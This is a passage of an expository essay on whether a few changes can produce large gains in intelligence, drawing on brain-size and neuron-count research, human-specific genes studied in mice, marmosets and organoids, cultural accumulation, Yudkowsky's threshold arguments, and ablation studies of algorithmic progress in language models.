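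In the other direction, a human brain a third of its present size would correspond to an IQ of about 57. Most people with an IQ of 57 can hold a conversation, which no chimpanzee has learned to do. The comparison is rough because chimpanzees can't be placed on the IQ scale, but it suggests that brain size accounts for part of the gap between the species and other changes account for the rest.

### Counting neurons

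Brain size can't matter in the same way in every species, because elephants and whales would then be far more intelligent than people. An African elephant's brain weighs nearly 5 kilograms and a sperm whale's about 8, compared with about 1.4 for a human's. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argued that brains of equal weight can contain very different numbers of neurons. She developed a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, staining the nuclei that come from neurons and counting those in a small sample.

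Herculano-Houzel's counts showed that brain size increases faster with the number of neurons in rodents than in primates. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as large, because its neurons are larger and more widely spaced, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only about 11 times as large. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. A rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain of about 35 kilograms, but a primate brain of human size would be expected to have roughly that many. In *The human brain in numbers* (2009), she therefore described the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain.

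Neuron counts also help to explain why elephants are not more intelligent than humans despite having larger brains. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues found about 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number, but almost all of them were in the cerebellum. The elephant's cortex had only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third as many as a human's, although it weighed about twice as much.

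In 2014, Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the cortex of a long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, contains about 37 billion neurons, more than twice Herculano-Houzel's figure for humans. They counted cells in thin slices and scaled up. Herculano-Houzel has argued that whale brains should have far fewer neurons. If their estimate is right, the number of cortical neurons can't by itself explain human intelligence either. Whales could be more intelligent than they appear, since they have no hands and are hard to test, but there is little evidence that they can reason abstractly as well as humans.

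Counting neurons also doesn't show how they connect. Two computers may have the same number of transistors but very different designs. So although Herculano-Houzel's results show that humans did not need an unusual way of packing neurons into a brain, they don't show that a chimpanzee's brain, enlarged in proportion, would think like a human's.

### Comparing primates

Comparisons within the primates avoid some of these difficulties, because their neurons are packed in similar ways. *The ten-million-year explosion* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Deaner and colleagues (2006), which pooled laboratory studies of primate cognition and found that one scale could rank groups of species correctly in more than 80% of comparisons. Great apes ranked highest. In 2007, Deaner and colleagues found that absolute brain size predicted performance better than brain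 size corrected for body size. For instance, capuchin monkeys have larger brains for their bodies than gorillas do, but gorillas have much larger brains overall and belong to the group that performs better.

In another study, Reader and colleagues counted reports of five kinds of behaviour in 62 species, including tool use and deception. A single factor, which correlated with brain volume, explained 65% of the differences between species. Researchers call this factor *G* to distinguish it from the *g* that describes differences between individuals.

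Brain size is hard to separate from the other traits of large apes. Beran and colleagues tested 116 animals from 12 primate genera on a task in which the rewarded choice changes partway through. Each genus's average score had a rank correlation of 0.83 with skull capacity and 0.87 with body size. They then fitted a formula that adds five points to the score for every extra 100 cubic centimetres of skull capacity and used it to estimate scores for extinct human relatives. A skull of 1,350 cubic centimetres, about the human average, would give a score of 60, and a Neanderthal with 1,500 would get 68. These scores are extrapolations, like the 43-point estimate, since no living nonhuman ape has a brain half that large.

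### Do species and individuals differ for the same reasons?

Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues believe that *G* is *g* on a larger scale. If they are right, the evidence from people and from other primates fits together. In earlier work that combined data on species and individuals, members of the team found that estimates of the two factors correlated at 0.918, but only when they estimated *g* from tests on which scores varied enough.

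That restriction is sensible, because a test that every animal passes can't reveal differences, but it also makes the result depend on the choice of tests. Two factors can also show up in the same tests but have different causes. A bad knee might slow a runner over both 100 and 200 metres, while a greyhound beats a dachshund at both distances because it has longer legs.

Other researchers think that individuals differ in *g* because of mutation load and other variation in how well their brains work, while species differ in *G* because of brain anatomy. Greyhounds' legs are all about the same length, so leg length would explain little of the difference in speed among greyhounds, but it would explain much of the difference between greyhounds and dachshunds. Similarly, most people's brains are within 20% of the average size, so the correlation of only 0.25 between brain size and intelligence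 among people doesn't rule out a large role for size in the differences between species or in human evolution.

Fossils can't settle whether larger brains caused higher intelligence, because they preserve skull size but not cognitive performance. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues estimated *G* for 68 extinct primates from the volume inside their skulls. They concluded that the biggest increase in *G* came after the human and gorilla lines separated about ten million years ago. Since these estimates come from brain volume, the increase largely reflects brain growth and is not separate evidence that size was responsible.

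### Breeding guppies for larger brains

Experiments, unlike comparisons, can change brain size and measure the effects. In 2013, the biologist Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues reported that they had bred guppies for larger or smaller brains relative to body size. After only two generations, the two groups differed in relative brain size by about 9%.

The fish then did a simple learning task in which either two or four symbols marked where the food was. Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones, but there was no such difference among males. The larger brains came with smaller guts, by about 20% in males and 8% in females, and the large-brained fish had 19% fewer offspring in their first brood.

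The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe objected that one learning task was weak evidence of better cognition, since the fish might have differed in appetite or motivation. Later, in 2019, Marhounová and colleagues counted neurons in females from the same breeding lines, whose brains by then differed in size by more than 15%. The large-brained fish had more neurons at about the same density, which at least ruled out the possibility that their brains contained only more supporting tissue.

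The guppy experiment is the best evidence that breeding for a larger brain can improve learning, but it did not isolate the effect of size. Selecting for a polygenic trait changes many variants at once, some of which could improve learning in other ways. A 9% difference is also within the ordinary variation in human brain size, so we can't infer from it what tripling a brain would do.

### Why human brains grew

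Yudkowsky thinks better algorithms were partly why the human brain grew. He argues that if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early human relative, had been enough to produce a modern human, evolution should have done it much sooner, since the size of an organ can change quickly. The guppy results support his claim about speed. If each line moved by half of the 9% difference, a brain that kept growing at that rate would quadruple in size in about 60 generations. Human ancestors took around five million years, or some 200,000 generations, so something other than a shortage of genetic variation must have slowed the brain's growth.

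Yudkowsky's argument starts from the energy that brain tissue uses. That energy can't go to the immune system or to offspring, so selection should enlarge the brain only until a little more tissue helps no more than using the same energy elsewhere. If a mutation lets a brain do the same work with less tissue, and the animal needs to be only clever enough to outwit a deer, its brain should shrink. Human brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky concludes that better algorithms must have made each extra bit of tissue more valuable. This resembles the Jevons paradox in economics, in which more efficient lamps may lead people to use so much more light that they spend more on it in total.

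A simple model shows how this could work. Let a brain of size *n* with algorithms of quality *a* do *a*√*n* units of useful mental work, and let each unit of size impose a burden equivalent to *c* units of work. The work minus the total burden is greatest when *n* = (*a*/2*c*)². If *a* doubles, the best size quadruples. The brain then does four times as much work, with a factor of two each from the better algorithms and the extra tissue.

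In the same model, making tissue half as hard to feed also makes the best size four times as large, with no change in the algorithms. Food may have become easier to get or digest. Herculano-Houzel and a colleague calculated that, on a raw diet like that of other apes, humans would have to eat for more than nine hours a day to feed their bodies and brains, and she argues that cooking removed this limit. Intelligence may also have become more useful when people started to make tools or compete in larger groups, which would have the same effect in the model as better algorithms. The growth of the brain shows that extra tissue became worth feeding, but it doesn't show why.

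Larger brains and better algorithms could also have driven each other's evolution. Yudkowsky notes that a better algorithm helps a larger brain more, just as a 1% saving is worth more to a larger company. A mutation that brings half the advantage has half the chance of spreading, and takes twice as long if it does. So improvements that gave almost no advantage in small brains could have spread easily once brains were large.

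The competing view is that human intelligence came mostly from scaling up the brain. The neuron counts support this view, as does the finding that absolute brain size is the best predictor of cognition in primates found so far. A few genes found only in humans can enlarge the cortex in laboratory animals, so at least some of the growth may have had simple genetic causes. Yudkowsky judged that size mattered less than algorithms, based partly on the history of AI up to 2013, before developers had made many of their largest gains by scaling up their systems. He admitted that he knew relatively little about how much greater size helps.

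One comparison supports Yudkowsky's position. Fernandes and colleagues (2020), whose work Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues summarize, estimated how fast different traits changed during primate evolution. *G* changed by about 0.15 standard deviations per million years, while brain size changed so slowly that its rate rounded to zero. If *G* really changed that much faster, most of the changes in primate cognition must have come from something other than overall brain size. But their measure of *G* came from counts of reported behaviour, which are much less precise than measurements of brain volume. Random errors make related species look more different than they are, which makes evolution seem faster. The cerebellum, which can be measured more precisely than behaviour, changed at about 0.10 standard deviations per million years, so the relative sizes of different parts of the brain may have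 mattered more than its total volume.

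## What separates humans from chimpanzees

Studies of how people differ miss any genetic change that everyone shares, so the best biological support for the claim that a few changes can greatly increase ability would come from comparing humans with chimpanzees. If a handful of shared changes turned a mind like a chimpanzee's into a human one, the claim would be right about at least one large jump, even though thousands of variants separate one person from another.

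### Counting the differences

In 2005, a consortium of geneticists published a draft of the chimpanzee genome. Where they could line it up with human DNA, about 1.2% of the letters differed. In a genome of three billion letters, that comes to about 36 million single-letter differences. The consortium also found roughly five million places where one species had gained or lost a piece of DNA.

The popular figure of "1 to 2% different" counts only single-letter differences and leaves out DNA that doesn't line up at all. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) sequenced six ape species almost completely, including repetitive stretches that earlier drafts had skipped. They could not align 12.5% to 27.3% of an ape genome one to one with another ape genome. That range covers all the species they compared, not only chimpanzees and humans.

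These larger percentages can also be misleading. In one of the team's alignments, about 89% of the human sequence outside the sex chromosomes matched chimpanzee DNA one to one, but only 93% matched another human's DNA. Much of the unmatched DNA is repetitive and varies within a species, so a good part of it probably has nothing to do with what makes humans unusual.

Other differences affect genes more directly. The 2005 consortium found that 29% of proteins were identical in the two species and that a typical protein differed by two of its building blocks, one changed in the human lineage and one in the chimpanzee lineage. With about 20,000 genes, some 14,000 proteins would differ at least slightly. Yoo and colleagues found 42 million letters of duplicated DNA specific to humans. Duplication can matter a great deal because a spare copy of a gene can take on a new function while the original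 keeps its old one. Yoo and colleagues also identified six genes, out of more than 19,000, that most other apes lack.

Many geneticists expect the important changes to be in DNA that controls when and where genes are active. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes* (Luo, Mangan and colleagues, 2026) looked for regions that changed unusually fast in human ancestors. It required at least 29 mutations in 500 letters, where the average rate would produce about three, and found 1,596 such regions, which make up 0.05% of the genome. Yoo's team had counted 3,268, but they had used a single human genome to represent the species, so they mistook some of the variation among people for differences from chimpanzees.

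Luo and colleagues tested fast-changing human DNA regions in developing brain and heart cells and found that some acted as enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity. But the same method found 2,517 fast-changing regions in chimpanzees, so humans don't stand out for having many. The human regions show signs of past selection but also tend to lie where mutations are unusually frequent, so a region may have changed quickly without becoming more useful.

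### Why most of the differences may do nothing

Chance alone could produce most of these millions of differences. Each copy of the genome that a parent passes on carries about 35 new mutations, so a population with 2*N* copies gains about 35 × 2*N* new mutations per generation. A mutation with no effect has a 1 in 2*N* chance of eventually spreading to everyone. Multiplying the two gives about 35 such mutations spreading to everyone per generation, whatever the size of the population.

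Yoo and colleagues estimate that the human and chimpanzee lines separated about six million years ago, or about 240,000 generations. In that time, the human line would have accumulated about 8.4 million changes by chance. The human share of the 36 million single-letter DNA differences between the species is larger, at about 18 million. Most of the rest of that share probably predates the split, because the shared ancestors were a large and varied population, and humans and chimpanzees often inherited different versions of the same stretch of DNA.

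Luo and colleagues think only a small fraction of the mutations are likely to contribute much to human traits. That could still be many mutations. If one in 10,000 of the 18 million mattered, there would be 1,800 important changes. For only five to matter, the fraction would have to be about one in 3.6 million. We can't tell which is closer to the truth by counting differences, so neither "only 1% different" nor "36 million differences" is evidence for or against the few-change claim.

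### Sapolsky's extra rounds of cell division

In *The 2% Difference*, the neurobiologist Robert Sapolsky explained how a few genetic changes might have been enough to separate humans from chimpanzees. Neurons from a human, a chimpanzee, a rat and a sea slug look alike under a microscope and work by the same electrical mechanism. The main difference, he argued, is the number of neurons.

In his simplified account, every embryo starts with one cell committed to producing neurons. It divides into two, those divide into four, and so on. A dozen or so rounds produce enough neurons for a slug, and another 25 produce enough for a human. Stopping a couple of rounds earlier produces a brain about a third as large, like a chimpanzee's. Relatively few genes control when division stops, and some of them differ between humans and chimpanzees.

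Each round of cell division doubles the number of cells, so tripling the number takes only about 1.6 extra rounds. *Developmental gene expression patterns driving species-specific cortical features* (2026) describes experiments that support the idea that a single control can strongly affect the number of neurons. Raising or lowering the activity of one gene, JUNB, in mice and in lab-grown human tissue changed how fast the parent cells divided, when they began to produce neurons and how many they produced in total. Humans and mice both have JUNB but use it at different stages. Because the study compared humans with mice, it doesn't show that JUNB changed after human ancestors separated from chimpanzees.

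Even if a few genes control brain size, evolution could have increased it through many changes, as the example of height shows. Sapolsky's account also explains only the number of neurons. Tripling brain size would add an estimated 43 or so IQ points, which seems too few to explain the difference between a chimpanzee and someone who can learn algebra.

Sapolsky went further and argued that humans needed only far more neurons of a few standard types, not a more complex frontal cortex. This claim looks weaker now that researchers have found human-specific genes that affect how neurons connect.

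### ARHGAP11B and the size of the cortex

ARHGAP11B is the most thoroughly tested of the human-specific genes. It arose about five million years ago, when a mutation duplicated part of an older gene, ARHGAP11A. Heide and Huttner (2020) explain in *Genetically modified non-human primate fetuses as models* that a second mutation, which changed a single C to a G, gave the copy its present function. This change causes cells to cut 55 letters out of the gene's message. Cells read the message three letters at a time, and 55 is not a multiple of three, so the cut changes how they read everything after it. As a result, the protein ends in a sequence of 47 amino acids found in no other animal.

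This ending is essential to the gene's function in the brain, so changing one letter had a large effect, but only because the duplication had already happened. The review *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis* explains that the protein works in mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy, and changes the metabolism of basal progenitors, dividing cells that produce many of the neurons in a large cortex. As a result, the progenitors multiply more.

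Researchers found ARHGAP11B by searching for genes that are active in human progenitors and absent from mice. *Human-specific gene ARHGAP11B promotes basal progenitor amplification and neocortex expansion* (2015) reports 56 candidates, of which ARHGAP11B was the most specific to these cells. Making mouse embryos produce large amounts of the protein increased the number of basal progenitors. According to the review *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly*, the normally smooth mouse cortex developed folds in half of the cases.

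Ferrets are a better test because their cortex is already folded and contains more of the relevant progenitors. *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex* (Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues, 2018) found that the gene increased the number of these progenitors and lengthened the period in which they produced neurons. The young ferrets had more neurons in the upper layers of the cortex, which connect its different regions.

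Both experiments used far more of the protein than a human fetus produces. Heide, Haffner and colleagues (2020, *Human-specific ARHGAP11B increases size and folding of primate neocortex*) avoided this by adding the gene, together with the human DNA that controls it, to marmosets, which are small monkeys with smooth brains. The marmoset fetuses produced about as much of the protein as human fetuses do. At 101 days of pregnancy, the marmosets' cortex was larger than normal and had begun to fold.

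The researchers did not let any of these marmosets be born. Heide and Huttner explain that the effects on behaviour were unpredictable and that a larger cortex might have caused suffering, for example through seizures. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence about anatomy in a primate but none about intelligence.

Chimpanzee tissue allows a more direct comparison. *Human-specific ARHGAP11B ensures human-like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* describes tests in organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. Adding ARHGAP11B to chimpanzee organoids doubled the number of basal progenitors. Blocking its protein in human organoids lowered the number to the chimpanzee level.

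We can't conclude that this gene accounts for the whole difference in progenitors, because other human-specific genes may also be necessary, and removing any one of them could then eliminate the difference. Organoids also don't reproduce the later stages of development, when much of the human cortex grows.

*Functional synergy of a human-specific and an ape-specific metabolic regulator* (2024) gives evidence that such genes can work together. Researchers crossed mice carrying ARHGAP11B with mice carrying GLUD2, which humans share with other apes. GLUD2 strengthened ARHGAP11B's effect on one type of progenitor but not on another. The effect of a human-specific change can therefore depend on older changes, so a mouse that lacks them may respond to it differently from an early human.

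### Other changes that affect brain development

Duplication also produced the NOTCH2NL genes. Humans have several working copies of these genes, while chimpanzees have only broken ones. In 2018, Fiddes and colleagues removed the genes from human organoids and found that progenitors turned into neurons too early. The same year, Suzuki and colleagues added one of the genes to human progenitors, which multiplied for longer and eventually produced more neurons. A cell stops dividing when it becomes a neuron, so delaying that change early in development can greatly increase the final number of neurons.

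People who lack the stretch of chromosome 1 that contains NOTCH2NL genes often have small heads, while people with an extra copy often have large ones. Both groups have a higher risk of developmental disorders. The stretch also contains other genes, so we can't attribute these effects to NOTCH2NL alone.

SRGAP2C affects the connections between neurons rather than their number. It is an incomplete copy of a gene that helps synapses mature, and its protein blocks the original gene's protein. Charrier and colleagues reported in 2012 that mouse neurons with SRGAP2C grew more of the tiny spines that receive signals, and that the spines took longer to mature. Human synapses also mature slowly, so this one duplication may have changed both how the cortex is wired and how long it develops.

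A change in the gene TKTL1 is more disputed. In 2022, Pinson and colleagues compared the form found in nearly all living people with the Neanderthal form, which differs by one amino acid. The modern form produced more progenitors in mice and ferrets, and human organoids with the old form had fewer. They concluded that modern humans probably had more neurons in the frontal cortex than Neanderthals did. Herai and colleagues objected in 2023 that some living people carry the old form, which makes it doubtful that this change separates modern human brains from Neanderthal ones. The change also came too late to explain the earlier growth in brain size, since Neanderthals had brains as large as ours without it.

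HARE5 is an enhancer that controls a gene involved in cell growth. In 2025, Jing Liu, Debra Silver and colleagues replaced the mouse version of this enhancer with the human one, and the mice's brains grew about 6.5% larger, with more neurons in the cortex. By editing human and chimpanzee cells, the researchers traced the human version's greater activity to four DNA letters that changed in human ancestors. Recordings of brain activity suggested that regions of the mice's cortex worked more independently, but the researchers did not test whether the mice learned better.

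Researchers have tested only a small share of the fast-changing regions, and the well-known results may be unusually strong ones. The review *So Fragile, So Human* (2026) describes another change, near the gene SOCS2, that makes human neurons grow longer branches. *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* (2025) links one region to flexible learning, but it also reports that earlier mouse experiments with human versions of such regions had found no defects attributable to the regions.

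### Do the animals think better?

Most of these experiments measured cells and tissue. The table also includes FOXP2, NOVA1 and NR2B, which researchers have tested mainly through behaviour.

| Gene or enhancer | Main effect on the brain | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| ARHGAP11B | More progenitors, larger cortex | More flexible memory and less anxiety in mice; not tested in marmosets |
| NOTCH2NL | Progenitors multiply for longer | Not tested |
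| SRGAP2C | More connections in the cortex | Mice learn a touch task better |
| TKTL1 (disputed) | More progenitors | Not tested |
| HARE5 | Larger cortex | Not tested |
| FOXP2 | Changes in circuits used for learning habits | Different calls and faster habit learning in mice |
| NOVA1 | Changes in how neurons process gene messages | Different calls in mice |
| NR2B (extra amounts) | Connections strengthen more easily | Mice learn several tasks better |

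Xing, Kubik-Zahorodna and colleagues studied mice that carried ARHGAP11B into adulthood (*Expression of human-specific ARHGAP11B in mice leads to neocortex expansion*, 2021). The mice had a larger cortex and better "memory flexibility", meaning they adapted more easily when what they had learned no longer applied. Wieland Huttner, who led the work, thinks this most likely indicates better cognition (MPI-CBG's *Human-specific gene makes mice smarter*). But the mice were also less anxious, and a calmer mouse may do better by exploring more, without being more intelligent.

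The evidence for SRGAP2C is similar. Schmidt and colleagues reported in 2021 that neurons in mice with the gene received more connections from elsewhere in the cortex, and that the mice were better at learning to tell textures apart with their whiskers. Both results show that a single human-specific gene can improve performance on a particular task, but neither gene gave mice an ability that no mouse had before.

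FOXP2 was once the most famous candidate for a gene behind language. In 2001, Lai and colleagues traced severe speech difficulties in about half the members of a London family to a mutation in this gene. The next year, Enard and colleagues found that two of the protein's amino acids had changed since humans split from chimpanzees, and that the surrounding DNA seemed to show selection within the last 200,000 years. These findings suggested at the time that one gene might have made modern language possible.

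Later studies have contradicted much of this story. In 2007, researchers found the same two changes in Neanderthals, so they are much older than 200,000 years. In 2018, Atkinson and colleagues analysed a larger and more varied set of genomes and found no sign of recent selection. The original result seems to have come from a small sample with too few Africans. FOXP2 is still important for speech, because people can't speak fluently when it fails, but this doesn't mean it is the gene that made speech possible.

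Mice that carry the human form of FOXP2 make different calls and have longer branches on some neurons deep in the brain. In 2014, Schreiweis and colleagues found that these mice were faster to turn a deliberate route through a maze into a habit. They did no better when a task required only one kind of learning, so the human form changes how two learning systems work together rather than improving learning in general. This could have helped with speech, which requires people to make many complicated movements automatic.

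NOVA1 could easily be mistaken for a language gene, as FOXP2 was. In 2025, Tajima and colleagues gave mice the human form of the NOVA1 protein, which differs from the Neanderthal form by one amino acid. Pups' calls to their mothers changed, and adult males courted females with more complex calls. Only six of about 650,000 people in a genetic database lacked the human form. But a change in mouse calls is not a step towards language, and nobody has shown that those six people speak or think differently.

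The clearest improvement in learning comes from a gene that doesn't differ in any important way between humans and chimpanzees. NR2B is part of a receptor that strengthens connections between neurons, and young animals produce more of it than adults do. In *Genetic enhancement of learning and memory in mice*, Tang and colleagues (1999) made adult mice produce more of it. These mice recognized objects after longer delays, learned to fear a place or a sound more readily, and found a hidden platform in a pool after fewer trials. They also stopped being afraid sooner once the danger had passed.

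One change can therefore improve several kinds of learning in a brain that already works well. Sequencing studies have not found such a change in people. But the mice still had mouse-level intelligence, and later work suggested that they also suffered more from lasting pain. Such a side effect may be one reason why the change had not already evolved.

In a recent experiment, a Stanford laboratory gave mice human neurons instead of single human genes. It prevented the mice from developing a cortex and filled the space with human brain tissue grown from stem cells. The commentary *Xenocortical mice* (2026) reports that these animals explored mazes and remembered where they had just been, much as normal mice do, although their behaviour differed in some ways. The human neurons contained every human-specific change in the genome. But the tissue was tiny and had to develop in a mouse's body within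 a mouse's lifetime, so the experiment is weak evidence about what those changes do in a full-sized human brain.

### How many changes did it take?

A fairly small number of genetic changes might have been enough to produce the difference in brain size alone. If each change enlarged the brain by 6.5%, as HARE5 did in mice, and the effects multiplied, 17 or 18 changes would triple its size. That is more than a handful, but far fewer than the thousands of variants behind differences in test scores. The real number could be much larger, because nobody knows whether HARE5 has the same effect in a primate or whether such effects multiply.

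Yoo and colleagues name four families of duplicated genes that experiments have linked to the growth of the human frontal cortex: NOTCH2NL, SRGAP2C, ARHGAP11 and TBC1D3. They also list hundreds of other candidate genes and regions that might contribute to differences among apes. Researchers chose to study the four families partly because a whole new gene is easier to notice and to transfer than a slight change in the activity of an old one. These families may explain most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees or only a small part of it.

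ARHGAP11B, NOTCH2NL and HARE5 mainly increase the number of neurons, which is not a change in design. SRGAP2C affects how neurons connect and FOXP2 affects how learning systems interact, so both are closer to design changes, but their known effects on behaviour are modest. If Yudkowsky is right that human and chimpanzee brains differ mostly in their algorithms, the best-studied genes may have had little to do with the most important changes.

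The evidence suggests that a few genetic changes had large effects on anatomy, among an unknown number of other changes. It doesn't show that these few would have produced a human mind without the rest, and no one will test that directly by raising a chimpanzee with these few changes.

### How much of the gap is in the individual brain?

Humans, unlike chimpanzees, build cities, but they do it together, using inherited tools, words and methods developed over thousands of generations. If most of the gap in achievement comes from this inheritance, individual human and chimpanzee brains may differ much less than that gap suggests.

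Human history is good evidence that culture is important. People 50,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, but no farms, writing or mathematics. Even capable people can be helpless without local knowledge. In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers had learned to eat a local fern called nardoo but apparently did not prepare it safely.

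In 2007, Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and cause and effect. They did far better on social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching somebody else. This suggests that humans start with a special talent for learning from others and that much of their later advantage comes from using it. But the children's brains had years of development ahead of them, so the result doesn't show that adults are no better than chimpanzees at reasoning about the physical world.

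A small improvement in learning from others could greatly increase what a population knows. If each generation invents one useful technique and passes on 90% of what it knows, the stock of knowledge settles at ten techniques, because at that point each generation loses one and gains one. If people pass on 99% instead, it settles at 100, and at 99.9% it reaches 1,000, even though nobody has become more inventive. A modest change in the brain could therefore produce a huge gap in achievement without an equally large gap in individual ability.

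Culture can't be the whole explanation, because apes that grow up among people don't acquire most of it. The bonobo Kanzi learned to communicate with several hundred symbols and understood spoken requests about as well as a two-year-old. Children with the same start go on to learn grammar and arithmetic, but Kanzi did not. Language also depends on the brain, so we can't neatly separate the effects of culture from those of biology.

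### Gains that happen only once

Yudkowsky considered this objection in 2013 because it threatens his forecast. If human ancestors gained most of their advantage when they became able to accumulate knowledge, that gain may be impossible to repeat, in which case better brains would bring much smaller returns in future. He accepts that we can't credit better brains with any gains we attribute to writing or to a larger population.

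He first replies that communication achieves little without individual ability. If a device could transfer skills directly between chimpanzees, they would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. A critic can answer that a human alone doesn't discover and harness electricity either, and that speech and writing changed how thinking accumulates across people and centuries.

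Yudkowsky then suggests that humans may have only just crossed this threshold. People pass on skills slowly and imperfectly. Thousands of copies of Einstein that could share their thoughts directly would accumulate knowledge much better, so most of the benefit might still lie ahead.

But he also recognizes that the first step could be worth more than all the later ones. Suppose progress in a population of 100 million depends on the largest body of work that anyone can build on. That body is one person's work if nobody can use anyone else's, and about a million people's work if people can use 1% of everyone's. Going from 1% to 100% then multiplies it only by another hundred. Yudkowsky objects to this model by asking why the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than writing or speech, although it came long after people had crossed the threshold.

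A second possible threshold is the ability to understand any idea. Humans can think about the number 37, which Yudkowsky believes chimpanzees can't represent, and perhaps nothing important lies beyond human understanding. He finds this argument much less convincing than the one from communication, because being able to follow any procedure doesn't give someone a mind suited to every problem. Some people never manage to understand linear algebra. With unlimited time and paper, they could in principle simulate John von Neumann's brain by hand, but they still wouldn't understand linear algebra themselves.

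His general answer is that every gain happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, and that it would be strange if such a young species had already passed every important threshold. That is a good reason not to treat human ability as a ceiling, but it doesn't show how much work the next threshold would take or whether a few changes would be enough. The AI researcher Paul Christiano also doubts that the speed of the last crossing is a guide to the next, because evolution had not been selecting for the abilities that later made technology possible.

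## How AI systems have improved: a few large changes or many small ones

AI researchers routinely train the same system with and without a particular change and compare the results. These experiments give more direct evidence on whether a few changes can produce large gains than anything in genetics, where nobody will raise a chimpanzee with a handful of human genes to see what it can learn. However, most of the AI experiments use systems far smaller than the ones people rely on.

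### How to measure the value of one change

A language model first learns by predicting text, a stage called pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how these predictions are scored. Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct token and average the results. This average is called the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92, and one that always gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

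In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system or put back an older version of it, then retrain the system to see what that part contributes. They often express the result as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computing power (compute) the old method would need to match the new one. If the old method needs 300 units of compute to reach a loss that the new one reaches with 100, the gain is 3. The gain measures savings in training compute, so a gain of 3 doesn't mean the model is three times as intelligent.

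For a long time the evidence favoured many small changes. In 2013, Grace studied several decades of progress in chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical software. According to Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), she found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much to this progress as better hardware, mostly in small steps.

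In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested dozens of published modifications to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They used one shared setup, and most of the modifications made no meaningful difference. Most of those that helped were either minor or came from researchers who had worked with the same code.

### The Transformer and the effect of scale

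In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from hundreds of published models that better algorithms had made pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which changes were responsible.

They began with ablations on a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The largest gain, 1.87, came from a better way of keeping the numbers inside the network in a stable range. A better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, gave a gain of 1.67. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44 and a newer activation function 1.17, while changing the learning rate schedule made almost no difference.

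The gains were even smaller in combination. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four parts of the Transformer at once and lost a factor of 1.33, whereas multiplying the separate results would have given 3.55. They compare reverting a single part to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it may run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't fit it. Reverting a single part can therefore exaggerate its contribution.

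The researchers also compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer can relate each token directly to all the earlier ones. At the smallest scale, a modern Transformer with all the smaller improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM.

But the advantage grew with larger models. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the rest of the loss by about 19% for the Transformer and 14% for the LSTM. An LSTM needs about 24 times more compute to match what a Transformer gains from ten times more, so the Transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in its compute.

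Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute that developers were using in 2023.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain in 2023 | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 | 8.5 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Total | about 3,360 | 11.7 |

The second row concerns how developers divide their compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and his colleagues advised them to spend most of any increase on larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed with a model called Chinchilla that training text should grow as fast as model size. Together, the first two rows account for 88% of the gain, measured in doublings.

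The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho's estimate. Better training data and many small innovations that nobody tested could explain some of the gap. The total also depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the models of 2023 used tens of thousands of times more compute. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. In either case, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction would account for most of the total.

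### Why a small test can miss a large improvement

Suppose a change reduces the compute needed to reach a given performance by a factor that grows as compute to the power 0.1. If the factor is 1 at the scale where a researcher tests the change, the old and new methods perform equally well there. With a thousand times more compute, the factor is 1,000^0.1, or about 2. With a million times more, it is about 4. A researcher who tests only small models would discard a change that could cut the compute needed for the largest ones by three quarters.

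Some changes harm small models and help only large ones, as Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* If the change in the example had a gain of 0.8 in the small test, it would look harmful, but its gain would be 3.2 at a million times the scale.

The gain from the minor changes may also grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from the four parts they reverted as constant, because the two versions of the Transformer improved at almost the same rate with scale. If the slight difference they measured is real, the gain would nearly double over a millionfold increase in compute, but it would still be tiny compared with 352.

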